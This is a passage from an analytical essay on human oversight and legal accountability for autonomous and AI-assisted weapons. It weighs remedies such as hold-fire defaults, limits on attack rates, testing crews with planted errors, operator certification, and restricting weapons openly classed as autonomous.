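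The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Ukraine's position, reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, is the most surprising, because few countries currently have more to gain from autonomous weapons. It is less surprising if Ukrainian officials expect a protocol to permit interceptors like Octopus, which attack other drones.

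In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case partly on a warning that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The same is true of an officer who approves a list of names without reading the files.

### Precautions in attack

The law of war already requires attackers to check their targets. The fullest statement of this duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's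 law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

Britain and several other countries take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds, a 10-minute check is not feasible, so the law does not require it. The law also cannot require much of an officer who has 20 seconds per target and no access to the evidence.

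The article's duty to check applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The general who set the pace could have allowed ten minutes per target, hired more analysts or given them the files. If more checking was feasible for the general, the general should have arranged it. On what seems the best reading, when the approving officer can't change the conditions, the duty to verify falls most heavily on whoever can. The officer must still refuse a plainly unlawful attack.

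Governments have disagreed over how far down the chain of command the duty reaches. Switzerland originally accepted these obligations only for officers at battalion level and above, and dropped that reservation in 2005. A rule like the original Swiss one would protect the junior officer at the console, but would also let a commander give the real decision to someone too junior to have the duty.

The duty to call off an attack has a similar weakness. It applies once a mistake becomes apparent, and no mistake becomes apparent to an operator who never has time to look. An army could in principle reduce how often this duty arises by keeping its operators busy, and the duty on planners has to prevent that.

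In practice, responsibility can be lost between the people who plan an attack and those who carry it out. After an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on whether to investigate. It concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. No software had recommended the target, so this gap can arise without AI, but a longer chain with more software gives each person more reason to blame someone else's information.

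### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the startled pilots to fly the aircraft themselves.

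Blame can fall on the operator without anyone planning it. Investigators start with the last person who touched the controls, because that person's action is easy to find in the records. The decision to cut training or raise the number of targets may have been made years earlier and involved dozens of people. Requiring a signature or a button press before each shot makes the problem worse, because it gives the impression that someone made a free choice.

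The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits Elish's account. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. Safety investigators had blamed both the operator and the company. But the operator had a working brake and several seconds to use it, so she had some control. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a clearer, military example. An Army board wanted him reprimanded for an order that he apparently didn't know would fire anything. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not become a crumple zone, since Central Command found that they had followed procedure.

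Some people have the opposite worry, that if critics persuade everyone a weapon was effectively autonomous, its commander may blame the machine. In 2019 the members of the UN weapons convention endorsed the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. But that principle does not establish which human is accountable. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who sincerely believed that the software worked may have had neither.

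Both worries are justified, and both can be addressed by finding out who could have changed the outcome, and when. An operator who approved a target reflexively because an officer demanded one approval every two seconds had far less influence over that target than the officer did. Calling the weapon effectively autonomous should therefore move responsibility up to the people who set the mode, the pace and the staffing. It does not excuse a commander, because somebody always chooses these things.

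Such an inquiry would be easier if commanders had to sign for those choices in advance. The Directive already requires care from people who authorise or direct a weapon's use as well as from those who operate it. A log could record who chose veto mode, how many targets per minute they expected, and what error rate they accepted. Commanders may dislike this, and some would probably become too cautious, but it is fairer than relying on the operator's button press to decide who is responsible.

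### Comparing the remedies

No single measure deals with every way an operator can fail. The main options fix different failures and have different drawbacks for a force under attack.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire by default | Inattention, lost links | Reflexive approval | Missed shots when a crew is slow |
| Limit the rate of attacks | Overload | Misplaced trust | Targets left alone in a mass attack |
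| Test with planted errors | Ignorance of how crews perform | Any fault nobody acts on | Crew time and delayed fielding |
| Certify crews | Unskilled operators | Conditions worse than the test | Fewer available crews |
| Train crews | Some misplaced trust | Missing time or information | Time away from duty |
| Admit autonomy and restrict it | Reliance on a nominal operator | The machine's remaining errors | Targets outside the limits |

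### Holding fire by default

In approval mode, a weapon holds fire by default when the operator is asleep or the link has failed. The mechanism is so direct that an experiment is hardly needed to confirm this. The Army adopted a version of approval mode for Patriot after 2003.

Whether it is the right default depends on how many of the machine's alarms are real. Suppose an operator doesn't respond. Let p be the chance that the flagged object is a missile, M the deaths if the crew ignores a real missile, and F the average deaths if the gun fires at something else. Holding fire costs fewer lives when:

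p × M < (1 − p) × F

This is the same as p < F / (F + M). If a missile would kill 200 sailors and every false alarm is an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold is 50%. On a quiet patrol where 9% of alarms are real, the expected deaths per unanswered alarm are 18 if the weapon holds fire and 182 if it fires. During a raid where 95% are real, they are 190 if it holds fire and 10 if it fires.

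But most false alarms are not airliners. If nine in ten are birds or radar clutter, F falls to 20 and the threshold to about 9%, so the two defaults are about equally dangerous on the quiet patrol. This is a strong argument for letting captains change the default as conditions change, as long as they switch back. It also supports separate defaults for different objects, such as holding fire on anything that flies like an airliner but firing on anything that flies just above the waves.

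### Limiting the rate of attacks

The simplest way to prevent overload is to stop the weapon from attacking faster than its operators can check targets. If three operators each need 30 seconds per target, the limit is six attacks a minute. In a raid of 40 drones over five minutes, they could check 30 and would have to leave ten. Most commanders would rightly reject such a limit for air defence, because ten unopposed drones may be far worse for a base under attack than an occasional mistake.

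The time needed for review is much less of a problem in planned strikes. Checking 1,000 proposed targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which 50 reviewers could finish in three hours and 20 minutes. Some mobile targets would escape in that time, but a building would still be there. An army that says it cannot spare 50 reviewers for a morning is choosing not to assign them.

No experiment has shown that limiting the rate of attacks makes weapon crews better at catching errors, and the evidence is indirect. Cummings and Guerlain's operators did worse with more missiles, but Shaw and Nave's participants deferred no less to a faulty chatbot when they had unlimited time. A limit gives crews time to check, but they may not use it.

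### Testing with planted errors

Testing crews with planted errors would show whether the other remedies work. For weapons that need senior review, the department already requires a demonstration that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment, but it does not specify what share of errors crews must catch. A reviewer could ask for that figure, and could ask for the same test before granting an exemption that depends on an operator.

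A crew that normally catches 90% of errors has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so catching all 29 is good evidence that a crew's real rate is above 90%. With one error in every 20 prompts, the test takes a manageable 580 prompts, or roughly ten hours at one a minute.

Such frequent errors make the test too easy. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A gun crew will probably also miss a larger share of errors in service, where errors are rare, than on the simulator. But if the test had only one error in every 1,000 prompts, it would need 29,000 prompts to include 29 errors.

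Airports deal with this by testing screeners at work. Software inserts false images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screeners afterwards whether they caught them. An army could similarly test the people who use target-recommendation software, by adding a known hospital or an invented militant to the queue and seeing who approves it. This would measure performance under real conditions and keep people alert. But the army might bomb a planted target because somebody forgot to remove it. There would therefore have to be a hard block further down the chain to prevent attacks on test entries, and planners would have to trust it completely. The risk is too great for a gun that fires within seconds of approval.

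### Certification and training

The Directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, but this shows only that they took a course. A certificate based on the share of errors a crew catches in a test would be more informative, particularly if it expired after a few months and listed the test conditions, such as a maximum of four targets a minute.

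Such certificates burden forces that are short of people. A brigade that loses most of its drone operators in a week, as one Ukrainian brigade reportedly did, will put uncertified replacements at the controls or stop flying. The certificates therefore suit peacetime navies better than armies in a long war, unless the army can train replacements very quickly.

Some experiments support training operators, but the benefit depends on what the training teaches. Skitka's students benefited from learning about typical errors, but not from an instruction to verify every prompt. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses in training checked the computer's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong,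 though they still didn't check everything they should have.

This suggests that crews should practise with a machine that fails in front of them. Such training is cheap compared with a new radar, but it can't give crews more time to act or replace a missing sensor, and its effect wears off if the machine then works perfectly for a year. It could also make crews so suspicious of the machine that they hesitate over a real missile.

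### Admitting autonomy and restricting the weapon

Alternatively, officials could assume that the operator will not catch the machine's errors in combat, class the weapon as autonomous, and limit what it can attack, where and for how long. The Red Cross proposed such limits in 2021 for autonomous weapons that it would not ban outright. It suggested allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and only in places without civilians.

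The effect of such limits is easy to estimate. Suppose a drone hunts for military trucks in an area with one civilian truck per square kilometre, and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. If it searches 100 square kilometres and examines every truck, it will make one mistake on average. If it searches five square kilometres, the average falls to 0.05, or one mistake in 20 flights. In a desert with one civilian truck per 100 square kilometres, the average is only 0.01 even when the drone searches 100 square kilometres. Longer searches add mistakes because more trucks drive into the area. If ten more civilian trucks arrive every hour, each extra hour adds 0.1 mistakes on average.

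The software can enforce these limits without a communications link, so they work even if the whole crew is asleep. They also make officials judge whether the machine is good enough by itself, without assuming that an operator will catch its errors.

The limits reduce military flexibility. A square of five square kilometres is little more than two kilometres wide, and a convoy moving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses it in under four minutes, so the drone has to arrive at the right moment or return with its warhead. An enemy who learns the limits can wait outside them or park among civilian trucks. If a weapon has avoided senior review because it was labelled semi-autonomous, the new label also requires its owners to get two rounds of approval from busy officials. These drawbacks matter, but letting a convoy escape is less serious than losing a ship, and limits on area barely restrict a ship's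 gun because it fires only at what comes near.

The Pentagon seems to expect pressure towards full autonomy. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April and quoted by NDTV, warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human control, according to *Bloomberg*, Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same report. If commanders expect to fight at that speed, it is better to approve weapons openly for autonomous use than to approve them on the assumption that someone will be checking.

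Officials can restrict a weapon and still keep its operator. An operator who catches even two of 20 errors is useful, and one who can shut the weapon down after the first mistake is more useful. The important change is that officials reviewing the weapon would give the operator credit only for errors that crews have caught in tests. A navy could then keep someone at the console of a gun in veto mode, close the surrounding airspace to airliners when it can, and tell its captains not to expect the operator to stop a mistaken first shot.
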